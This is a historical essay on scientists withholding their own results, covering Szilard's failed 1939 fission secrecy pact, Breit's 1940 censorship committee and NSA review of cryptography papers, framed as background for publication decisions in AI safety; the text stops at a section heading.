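# Scientists who withheld their own results: nuclear fission, cryptography and what they teach about secrecy in AI safety

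## Why scientists publish, and why some have chosen not to

Voluntary self-censorship in science means that researchers withhold their own findings, without legal compulsion, because they fear how others would use the results. In the best-known case, physicists in the United States and Europe tried in 1939 and 1940 to keep findings about uranium from Nazi Germany. From the 1970s, university researchers who studied codes and ciphers came under pressure to let an American intelligence agency read their papers before publication. Both groups belonged to a profession that treats publication as a duty, and had to decide whether a discovery was too dangerous to publish.

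AI researchers now cite these histories because they face a similar decision. Publishing a result about how to build or attack an AI system may help someone who would misuse it, but outside experts need to read a safety claim to check it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk of such misuse an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

### What publication does for science

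In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms to which scientists hold one another. He called one of them "communism", meaning that a finding belongs to the whole scientific community and its discoverer has no right to control its use. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". In return for giving up control, discoverers get recognition, as Robert Boyle did when a law was named after him. They can get it only by publishing, and because it goes to whoever came first, scientists quarrel over priority.

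Merton's evidence was largely scientists' disapproval of those who broke the rule. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left important discoveries unpublished, apparently out of modesty. Later generations admired his talent but thought he had behaved badly. Merton took this to show that scientists condemn suppressing a discovery even when nobody gains by it.

Publication also exposes mistakes. Merton doubted that scientists were unusually moral people and attributed their honesty to the scrutiny of fellow experts, who can test a public claim for themselves. His belief that science was almost free of fraud now looks mistaken, but scrutiny does help keep scientists honest, and it works only on claims that other people can see.

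Scientists also publish so that later researchers can use their results. The British physicist John Desmond Bernal, a Marxist, argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1938) that each scientist's work depends on predecessors and colleagues and bears fruit only through successors. He too called this communism. In his 1939 book of the same title, he used the point to argue against secrecy, writing in a line Merton quotes that modern science grew up together with "a definite rejection of the ideal of secrecy". He cited the French naturalist Réaumur, whose readers had objected when he printed trade secrets about making steel. Réaumur replied by asking whether discoveries belong so completely to their discoverers that the public has no right to them. *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart's 1976 study of the fission physicists, cites Bernal's book for a stronger view, common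 among the socially engaged scientists of the 1930s, that interference with open criticism would pervert science as well as slow it down.

Forty years later, a dispute over whether open American research was helping the Soviet military led to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Its panel of American scientists and engineers wrote that controls on communication cut off informal feedback, delay the discovery of errors, narrow the range of critics and make it harder for scientists to find out what others have already done. Controls may also drive the best students into other fields. In favour of openness, the panel wrote that the free circulation of details about the transistor in the early 1950s gave the American electronics and computer industries an extraordinary push. One favourable example doesn't measure the effect of openness, but the panel's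 list of harms is a useful guide to what to look for when scientists stop publishing.

The panel also distinguished basic scientific results from know-how, the sequence of practical steps that turns a principle into a working product. Know-how often has a direct military use, while a published result in basic science seldom does. People mostly acquire know-how by working beside someone who already has it, so withholding a paper protects some kinds of knowledge much better than others.

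Historians have since become wary of Merton and Bernal's account. Vermeir and Margócsy (2012), in *States of Secrecy*, point out that Merton wrote in an anti-fascist journal at a politically charged time, when claiming that science was open by nature was also a way to defend democracy. Research over the following decades found secrecy nearly everywhere in the history of science, from guilds that guarded craft techniques to the Spanish empire, which guarded its knowledge of Atlantic trade. Openness is better understood as a norm that scientists profess and their institutions reward, but that scientists often fall short of. The norm still matters here because a physicist who withholds a paper gives up credit for the discovery, the only form of ownership the profession recognises.

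### Four ways of withholding a result

Every scientist withholds results for a while. Weart describes a centuries-old habit of waiting until the work is ready, so that no garbled version spreads and no rival can use a hint to reach the next result first. This delay fits the norm of publication because it ends in print and protects the author's credit. Commercial interests can prolong it, since a patent application can hold up a paper and a company may keep a trade secret for good. A survey that Vermeir and Margócsy cite found that 50% of scientists felt safe discussing their ongoing work with others in 1966, but only 26% in 1998. The two historians attribute much of the change to competition and money. Fear of misuse, the motive for self-censorship, is not part of their explanation.

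A voluntary pact among researchers is meant to keep a result away from people who might do harm with it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to arrange one in 1939. No court enforces such a pact, and the reward system of science works against it, because a laboratory that refuses to join can publish first and take the credit that the members have given up. Nearly everyone who could find the result therefore needs to join. It also helps to record who found the result first while the paper remains unpublished.

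In prepublication review, an author submits a paper before publication to an authority or committee, which may ask for changes, delay or suppression. The reviewers may be fellow scientists, but a state can also ask to review papers. By 1982 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, was reading cryptographers' manuscripts under a voluntary agreement and negotiating changes. The National Academies panel doubted that this model would suit other fields. For a narrow class of sensitive, government-funded work, it suggested a contract requiring the author to send the manuscript to the journal and the funding agency at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, and the university would keep the right to publish. The government could still classify research it had funded, so authors might find its requests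 harder to refuse than a colleague's.

Classification is a state's legal power to restrict information and punish its disclosure. In the American system of 1982, as the National Academies panel described it, about 7,000 officials could mark information confidential, secret or top secret. To read it, a person had to be found trustworthy and have an official reason. Classification covered only information that the government owned, controlled or had commissioned, and it exempted basic research with no clear relation to national security. Export controls could also require a licence before an American passed certain technical data to a foreigner, even in conversation inside the United States. Under the constitutional protection of free speech, however, American courts treat a ban imposed before publication as the least tolerable kind of restriction.

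The government can normally classify only information with which it has some prior connection. Nuclear information is the main exception. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons and fissionable material. Under an interpretation that became known as "born secret", such information is restricted from the moment anyone conceives it, whether or not that person works for the government. No statute that broad has ever covered cryptography. A 1933 law forbids the unauthorised publication of official diplomatic codes, but it binds only people who obtained them through government employment.

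### Fission, the chain reaction and the moderator

An atom has a small, dense nucleus made of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Because like charges repel, a nucleus pushes away any proton that approaches it. The neutron, which James Chadwick identified at Cambridge in 1932, is not repelled and can strike a nucleus directly (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). In fission, a neutron enters a uranium nucleus, which splits into two lighter ones. The fragments together weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass turns into energy according to Einstein's equation *E = mc²*. Splitting one uranium atom releases roughly fifty million times as much energy as burning one carbon atom.

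A single fission is still far too small to notice. The process is useful, or dangerous, because each fission also releases neutrons, about 2.5 on average by Weart's figure. These can split further nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on *k*, the number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The rest escape from the material, or some nucleus absorbs them without splitting. After *n* rounds, one fission has become *kⁿ* fissions. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and at exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a power reactor. If *k* were 2, eighty rounds would produce about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, the whole sequence takes around a millionth of a second.

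Natural uranium makes this difficult. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. About 0.7% is uranium-235, which fissions readily. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, but fission releases fast neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons by colliding with them. Light nuclei do this best because a neutron loses more energy when it hits a nucleus closer to its own mass. In one collision, a neutron can lose up to 89% of its energy to a nucleus of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water, up to 28% to carbon, and less than 2% to uranium.

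A good moderator must also absorb very few of the neutrons it slows. Ordinary hydrogen absorbs too many to work with natural uranium. Carbon, in the form of graphite, was cheap and plentiful, but it would work only if it absorbed almost none. Physicists have to measure a material's tendency to absorb neutrons, called its absorption cross section, and impurities can easily distort the result. A laboratory could therefore rely on one difficult measurement to decide whether to build its reactor from a common material or look for a very scarce one.

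The bomb depended on many findings rather than a single secret. Weart lists a series of them, made by groups in several countries: that neutrons split uranium, that fission frees more neutrons and how many, that uranium-235 is the isotope responsible, that a reactor can work with a suitable moderator, and that carbon is one. Two more led directly to weapons. A reactor can turn uranium-238 into plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb, and enough uranium-235 can be separated for an explosion, as at Hiroshima. Anyone who hoped to keep the bomb from an enemy by withholding findings had to choose which ones, usually before knowing which would matter most.

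### Ciphers, keys and public-key cryptography

A cipher is a method of scrambling messages, and a key is the short secret value that selects one scrambling among many. The simplest textbook cipher shifts every letter forward in the alphabet, and the key is the number of places. With a key of 3, "attack" becomes "dwwdfn". An eavesdropper who knows the method has only 25 keys to try. Modern ciphers commonly use keys of 128 binary digits, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

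A cipher can have a large number of keys and still be unsafe. If each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter in an arbitrary order, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but a patient amateur can still read a long English message by counting symbols, since the most common one probably stands for *e*. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, involves finding shortcuts like this. A cipher's designer may easily miss a shortcut that someone else will see, so cryptographers came to prefer designs that stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. This rule is known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

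Until the 1970s, open research on ciphers assumed that sender and receiver must share a secret key before they could communicate securely. Embassies and armies could send the key by courier, but that is impractical for a shopper and an online store that have never met. Public-key cryptography removes the requirement by giving each user a pair of related keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message to that user, but only the private key, which the user keeps secret, can unscramble it. Reversing the roles of the keys produces a digital signature, which the owner creates with the private key and anyone can check with the public one.

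The trick depends on a mathematical operation that is easy to perform and hard to undo. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in far less than a second, but no published method can recover the primes from their product in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers. People trust such a system largely because many capable people have publicly tried to break it and failed. Openness therefore plays a more direct role in cryptography than in physics, since there is little reason yet to trust a cipher that few outsiders have attacked.

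The subjects also differ in whether the danger can be fixed after a discovery. Nobody can change the properties of uranium that make fission possible, but when a cryptanalyst finds a weakness in a cipher, its users can switch to another one, although messages that an enemy has already recorded remain exposed. Withholding can therefore allow time for repairs, provided that the people who have to make them hear about the weakness first.

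### Four questions to ask of each case

People who argue about whether scientific secrecy "worked" often have different things in mind. Four questions help to keep them apart.

1. Whom did the people who withheld a result mean to keep out? A hostile government, a rival laboratory and the general public call for different measures, and a step that stops one may do nothing about another.
2. Whom did they in fact keep out? Spies may carry a secret across a border. Outsiders may also reach it by independent rediscovery, which means finding the withheld result without access to it. Even where neither happened, it remains to ask whether the outsiders would have recognised the result as important and had the means to use it.
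3. What did the secrecy cost in scrutiny and trust? Some of this leaves a visible record, such as an error that outside readers caught as soon as they saw the work. Research that never took place, because nobody could read the paper that would have prompted it, is much harder to count.
4. How did participants and historians judge it later? Participants know what they feared at the time, but they also have reputations to protect and could see only part of what was going on. The physicists of 1939 misread one another's intentions at several points, and it took private papers and interviews, decades afterwards, for Weart to reconstruct what each side had known.

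## Szilard's failed pact of 1939

Leo Szilard first proposed that physicists keep quiet about chain reactions in 1935, more than three years before anyone knew that a uranium nucleus could split. He had fled Nazi Germany for London in 1933. That September he read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale as moonshine. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow co-edited from tapes he made around 1960, he then realised, as he crossed a London street, that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know which element would do this. But he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he could see that the idea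 might lead to such a bomb.

### A secret patent and a letter to Oxford

In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction. Patents are normally public, and under British law an inventor could keep one secret only by assigning it to the government. The War Office rejected Szilard's offer of the patent on 8 October 1935, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online history of the bomb. The Admiralty accepted it in 1936, and it stayed secret until 1949.

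Szilard's secret patent concealed very little. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that the patent described what would follow if a suitable reaction existed, when no experiment had yet found one. Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Wellerstein thinks that Szilard made the patent secret mainly to get British officials to examine the idea and perhaps pay for research, and that he never expected it to stop the Germans. Szilard himself said only that he did not want the patent to become public because he knew what a chain reaction would mean.

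In 1935 Szilard made a more ambitious proposal. He wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, suggesting that nuclear physicists agree to share results in the dangerous area only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart found that Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he was after money, because he took out patents. Szilard foresaw the difficulty, writing that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

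Lindemann later remembered a different proposal. In July 1945 General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the American bomb project, wrote to him seeking evidence against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Dannen, 1995) reproduces the reply. Lindemann told Groves that Szilard had always had "rather a bee in his bonnet" about the international implications, and recalled that before the war Szilard had wanted scientists to agree not to lend themselves to any lethal use of chain reactions. That agreement would have covered weapons work, whereas the 1935 letter concerned who could read the results. Szilard may have suggested both, or Lindemann may have forgotten the details of a scheme that had made little impression on him.

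By the end of 1938 Szilard had nearly given up. His latest candidate, indium, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Early in January 1939 Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton, told him that Otto Hahn in Berlin had found that uranium breaks in two. Szilard saw at once that the fragments ought to emit spare neutrons. On 26 January he telegraphed the Admiralty to keep the patent in force.

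### What Fermi and Szilard meant by caution

Szilard thought the two people most likely to have the same idea were Enrico Fermi, who had just reached Columbia University in New York from Fascist Italy, and Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He was eager to speak to both, but a fever kept him in bed for a week or more. By the time he recovered, Fermi had already talked about a possible chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington.

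Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the subject ought to stay secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and could sustain a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

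In Szilard's view, both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. They also disagreed about the odds, since Szilard thought it very likely that fission released neutrons. But Rabi's reply shows why agreeing on the odds would not have been enough. Fermi was following a good rule for a laboratory, where announcing too much too early misleads other scientists. Szilard was comparing the harm from each possible mistake. Unnecessary secrecy would delay some papers, but Germany might gain a head start on a new weapon if Fermi was wrong. This comparison assumed that secrecy would work, which Fermi doubted.

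Fermi and Szilard's quarrel continued after the pact failed. In *Fermi and Szilard* (2002), the physicist Nina Byers, who had studied under Fermi and worked for Szilard in Chicago, quotes Szilard's recollection that the two rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war". Nearly all of this comes from Szilard, who told it some twenty years later, and Fermi left no comparable account of his side.

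### A letter that promised a cable

Late in January a telegram from Hans Halban, one of Joliot's collaborators, reached Columbia for George Placzek, a physicist who had just come from Paris. A secretary opened it by mistake, and Szilard learned that it read "Joliot's experiments secret". He took this for the ordinary secrecy of a scientist protecting unfinished work from rivals, and concluded that Joliot was studying fission. Joliot had only just begun doing so. Weart established that his fission experiments started after Placzek had left Paris, so the telegram may have concerned something else.

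On 2 February Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Joliot in Paris. He said he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable he might have to send in some weeks. He explained that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible and might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. Physicists in New York had discussed keeping such work out of the journals and asking colleagues in England and France to do the same, but had reached no conclusion. Szilard would cable if they did. He also invited Joliot to send any results and to say whether he thought publication should stop.

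In his *Reminiscences*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that he personally felt nothing should be published if fission turned out to release neutrons. But he made no such request in the letter, and a reader in Paris could reasonably have put it aside until the cable came. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but he didn't mention secrecy. Joliot's group now knew it had a strong competitor who gave no sign of holding anything back.

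No cable came. Lew Kowarski, the third member of the Paris team, later recalled that they thought the physicists in New York had probably abandoned the idea. "We simply published," he said. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in mid-March and reported that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits.

### Columbia delays its papers

Szilard had meanwhile done the experiment himself. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium, and had a block of beryllium shipped from Oxford. Gamma rays from the radium knock slow neutrons out of the beryllium, so if these split uranium and fast neutrons come out, the fast ones must come from fission. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw them in a single afternoon, using a detector Zinn had built at Columbia. *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the US Department of Energy, quotes him as saying later that he had little doubt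 that night that the world "was headed for grief". Fermi borrowed the neutron source for an experiment of a different design and found the neutrons too.

The Columbia groups estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. A chain reaction needs at least one of these, on average, to cause another fission, so it looked only just possible. On 15 March, as the groups were finishing their papers, German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent the papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the next day.

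Three days later Szilard met Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, in Washington. Szilard and Teller wanted the papers kept secret. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long argument he said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He agreed to have the journal delay the papers indefinitely.

The agreement was in doubt almost immediately. While still in Washington, the physicists learned about the French paper in *Nature*, and Fermi decided that secrecy no longer had a purpose. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that Columbia could force Joliot to stop publishing by staying silent, since the Americans could read French results while the French could not see theirs. This would have put some pressure on Joliot, but he would have received the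 credit for everything he published, and German physicists could have read it too. Fermi was not persuaded, so he and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took some weeks to make it.

### The terms, and who accepted them

Szilard's friends used the delay to recruit supporters. One friend, the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf, was close to Halban, so he and Szilard drafted a telegram to Halban in Weisskopf's name. They sent it on 31 March, eight weeks after Szilard had promised it by letter.

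Under the scheme in the telegram, physicists would continue to send papers to journals, so that the journals could certify who had made a discovery first. The journals would not print a paper until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Szilard had proposed the restricted circulation in 1935, but the certificate of priority, which protected the physicists' credit, was new. The telegram did not specify who would judge when the danger had passed or set a date for a review.

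Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, about a "remote but not negligible" chance of grave misuse in Europe, and asked whether *Nature* and the Royal Society would help. Wigner wrote to the Cambridge theorist Paul Dirac, asking him to support Blackett and warning that American scientists could lose out if they held back alone. The replies were better than one might have expected. Blackett and another prominent British physicist, John Cockcroft, promptly agreed to support the plan, and expected the two publishers to cooperate.

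Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, was visiting the United States at the time. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and doubted even more that physicists could hide important results from military experts. He went along anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cable him and wait for an answer before publishing anything in the field. He apparently did not post it immediately.

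At the Carnegie Institution in Washington, Richard Roberts and his colleagues had also seen neutrons coming from uranium. Radioactive decay in the fragments released these neutrons over several seconds, and there were too few to sustain a chain reaction. The Washington group promised to withhold future papers. Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, which left only the French still to agree. Tate saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put any newcomer to the subject in touch with the group.

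### Why the French refused

Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's neutrons were the harmless delayed kind and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. In his final reply, Joliot said he had studied the question and thought it best to publish now.

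He gave his reasons in a letter to Szilard of 19 April. He wrote that he understood the concern and agreed with a pact in principle, but that other laboratories were working on the problem, and both scientific journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy fission might release. An agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. Read literally, that includes the German laboratories, which the pact was supposed to prevent from seeing the results. He said these were his only reasons, but Weart found several more, drawing on the team's later recollections.

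A partly mistaken news report may have contributed to the French refusal. A second Science Service release, dated 16 March, described the French discovery as a confirmation of what Roberts had already announced, though Roberts had observed a different effect. The French had very probably seen the release, which implied both that the Americans had beaten them and that the central fact was out. But Joliot still refused after Szilard corrected the mistake by cable, so the report cannot have been the deciding reason on its own. The French had also published the existence of true fission neutrons themselves. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a *Physical Review* letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the pact, and leaves out almost everything else that the French weighed.

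The French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, and feared that rivals would overtake them. This was reasonable given what they knew. The promised cable had taken eight weeks, Fermi had written without mentioning the idea, and as far as they could tell, its only backers were two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. Joliot knew Szilard, and had offered him the use of an accelerator in 1937, but had no reason to think he spoke for American physics. The French learned from the telegram of 31 March only that "various physicists" had delayed their papers, not that Fermi was one of them or that Bohr was being consulted. Weart thinks a message from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the scheme more plausible. The French also overestimated the competition, since only Columbia was attempting anything similar at the time of their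 first experiment.

Joliot's team hoped to develop industrial nuclear power and thought that losing the race to publish would make it harder to raise funds. The certificate of priority did little to address this concern, because an unpublished manuscript is not much use in persuading funders.

The French believed that an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Everyone at the time imagined a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. Nobody had seriously considered separating enough uranium-235, and plutonium had not yet been discovered. Their estimate was therefore sound on the evidence of April 1939. But it was a weaker argument for publishing immediately, because they thought reactors were likely, and better knowledge of chain reactions would help in building either a reactor or a bomb.

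Even if every invited laboratory kept its word, manuscripts circulating through four countries would probably leak to Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions. Fermi and Bohr had made the same objection. It was plausible, but nobody in 1939 had any experience to check it against.

Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. Fermi shared these views but agreed to delay publication when his colleagues outvoted him. Joliot had no majority around him in favor of delay, and the people asking him to wait were across the Atlantic.

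Together, the reasons made refusal defensible, though a cable to Fermi could have settled the worst doubts about rivals.

### What the French paper set off

At Columbia, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless. Szilard maintained that Pegram's decision rested on a false premise. Rabi had visited Illinois and discovered that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, which suggested that they were already spreading across the country. But Goldhaber knew because Szilard had told him, under a promise of secrecy. Weart adds that Pegram did not know how many other physicists had agreed to the scheme. Szilard gave in and cabled Joliot that Columbia would publish. The papers appeared on 15 April. Byers's account, in which Szilard won the argument over secrecy and the uranium results waited until after the war, is true of some later work but not of these papers.

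On 7 April the French had sent *Nature* their own estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. It came out on 22 April and put the figure between three and four. The true value is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. A chain reaction can lose about 70% of its neutrons and still keep going if each fission releases 3.5, but only 60% if each releases 2.5.

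Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education and, independently of him, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper led to officially supported research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

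### How close the pact came

Weart judged that the campaign came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously, and there is a good case for this. Physicists in America and Britain had agreed, Bohr had gone along, and one team's consent was missing. The existence of fission neutrons had been public since mid-March, but the German letters came after the paper that reported how many there were, which suggests that the number mattered. The pact would not have had to last long in Europe, because scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war began in September. If the scheme had worked as designed, British physicists would have seen the French manuscript, so Thomson could still have raised the alarm before the Germans saw it.

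The opposite view is that there was no secret left to protect. Fission had been public since January, and German chemists had discovered it. Badash and colleagues found that the prospect of an atomic bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939, and Science Service had mentioned an explosive chain reaction in a February headline. Bohr thought at the time that the matter was already public. Even Weisskopf remembered the effort as hopeless, though he and his friends felt they had to try. Other scientists could also find the missing number independently. Few laboratories had the equipment and the interest to look for fission neutrons, but Szilard and Zinn had found them in an afternoon.

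The two views partly concern different secrets. No pact in April 1939 could have hidden the idea of a uranium bomb, but one might have kept the neutron count out of print for some months and so delayed German scientists' first approaches to their government. Any estimate of how much that would have slowed German research is a guess, because physicists in Germany could have measured the number themselves.

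Wellerstein credits the campaign with a modest success because it made physicists think about secrecy in practical terms and prepared the way for the more effective censorship of 1940. As early as 5 July 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, he hoped physicists might still stop certain kinds of publication and set up "a sort of second line of defense".

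## The physicists' censorship of 1940 and what it kept from Germany

When war broke out in September 1939, the French stopped publishing on fission, which removed the main obstacle to Szilard's plan. The British and Germans stopped too, but American and Soviet journals went on printing fission papers. Persuading American physicists and a few editors would now be enough to keep most useful results from Germany.

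### Papers held back one at a time

Szilard hoped at first that the US government would take charge. In October 1939, a letter from Einstein had prompted President Roosevelt to set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard suggested to Briggs that physicists who withheld papers before they were established should get a supplement to their university salaries, perhaps from a special fund. Weart thinks Szilard was answering objections from the younger men at Columbia. The 1939 scheme had offered them only a certificate of priority, which would have been little help in finding a job.

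The committee was nearly inactive and left the matter to the physicists. At a meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended as an observer, suggested that the people working on uranium get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary on themselves.

Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a long paper that calculated how a reactor would behave and concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. The paper also gave him a way to put pressure on Washington. In a second letter, which *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) reproduces, Einstein warned that Szilard was sending a journal a detailed method for setting up a chain reaction, and that the journal would publish it unless somebody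 held it up.

In April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured neutron absorption in carbon, using four tons of graphite. They found very little absorption, so graphite looked like a workable moderator. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had decided a year earlier that secrecy was hopeless, reconsidered and asked Fermi to withhold the result, and Fermi did.

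Late in May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a copy of a letter he had written for the *Physical Review*. Turner argued that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn, in several steps, into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. He thought his speculation too wild to do any harm, and told Szilard he had trouble seeing the principle behind the secrecy, since newspapers had just publicised the separation of uranium isotopes. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard saw that chemists could separate a new element from uranium far more easily than anyone could separate two uranium isotopes. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, which implied that officials were organising a wider effort. No such effort existed, but Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

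### The neptunium paper

Szilard's private appeals could persuade only people who thought to ask him or whose research he knew about. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and identified element 93, now called neptunium. This was the first step in Turner's sequence. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

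It is hard to show that McMillan and Abelson's paper helped Germany. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a theorist in the German uranium project, told the Army Ordnance Office in July 1940 that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new fissionable element. He meant element 93, although McMillan and Abelson had reported that it decays within days, so he may not have read their paper yet. If he read it later, it could have turned his attention to element 94, plutonium, but he already had the main idea.

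The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov used the American work. In March 1943, after finding hints in intelligence reports of a bomb made from something produced in a reactor, he went back to the *Physical Review* papers on elements beyond uranium. He then wrote to a deputy premier that this route would avoid separating isotopes. One of them, McMillan and Abelson's letter, had been in print for almost three years, but Kurchatov saw what it meant for a bomb only after reading the intelligence reports.

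### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had known Szilard and Wigner for years and had talked with them at length about secrecy. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he proposed at a committee meeting of its National Research Council that scientists censor papers on fission. Smyth places this meeting in April 1940 and Weart around the beginning of June. The council set up a general committee for all fields of military interest, and Breit headed its uranium subcommittee. He recalled in a telephone interview, recorded in Weart's notes *Gregory Breit* (1975), that he had described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

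Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him any fission paper they had doubts about publishing. He then mailed copies to the other committee members, who included Briggs, Pegram, Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey, and told the editor what they had decided. Journals published the harmless papers, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, perhaps as a book, giving the original date of each and acknowledging the author's public spirit. Within a few weeks the procedure covered all American fission research.

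These terms were close to those cabled to Paris in 1939, but now a named group decided when a paper was safe to publish, and the request came from a member of the National Academy. The war had also changed people's minds. As German troops pursued the remains of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan worked, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. He now felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis", although the United States did not enter the war for another eighteen months.

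The subcommittee had no legal power, and nobody had officially cleared its members or advisers, so Breit had to judge whom to trust. By his account, he left Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against Szilard, and he had great difficulty over the German-born physicist Hans Bethe, whom somebody in a high position considered unreliable. The government's judgement was no better. Byers cites an August 1940 Army intelligence report on Fermi and Szilard as a sign of the investigators' incompetence.

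Smyth called the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful, and congratulated American scientists on their complete cooperation. He hoped the authors would get their credit after the war, which they did, but not until 1946. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), John Tate, still the editor of the *Physical Review*, had 18 withheld letters and articles ready that March. He worried about criticism and consulted Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, who agreed that further delay would harm research but warned of "spy scare hysteria". Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee, advised Tate that the papers belonged to their authors and that he had no legal duty to consult anyone, but thought a prudent editor should do so anyway in case something in them fell under the Espionage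 Act.

Many of the papers appeared in the April issue. One was *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, the letter in which Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues had first reported signs of element 94. According to the note printed with it, the letter was received on 28 January 1941 and "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". Seaborg and McMillan won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951, so the five-year delay did not deprive them of credit for the discovery. Their case is less informative about junior authors, who had more to lose from a gap in their publication record.

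### Would the carbon figure have helped Germany?

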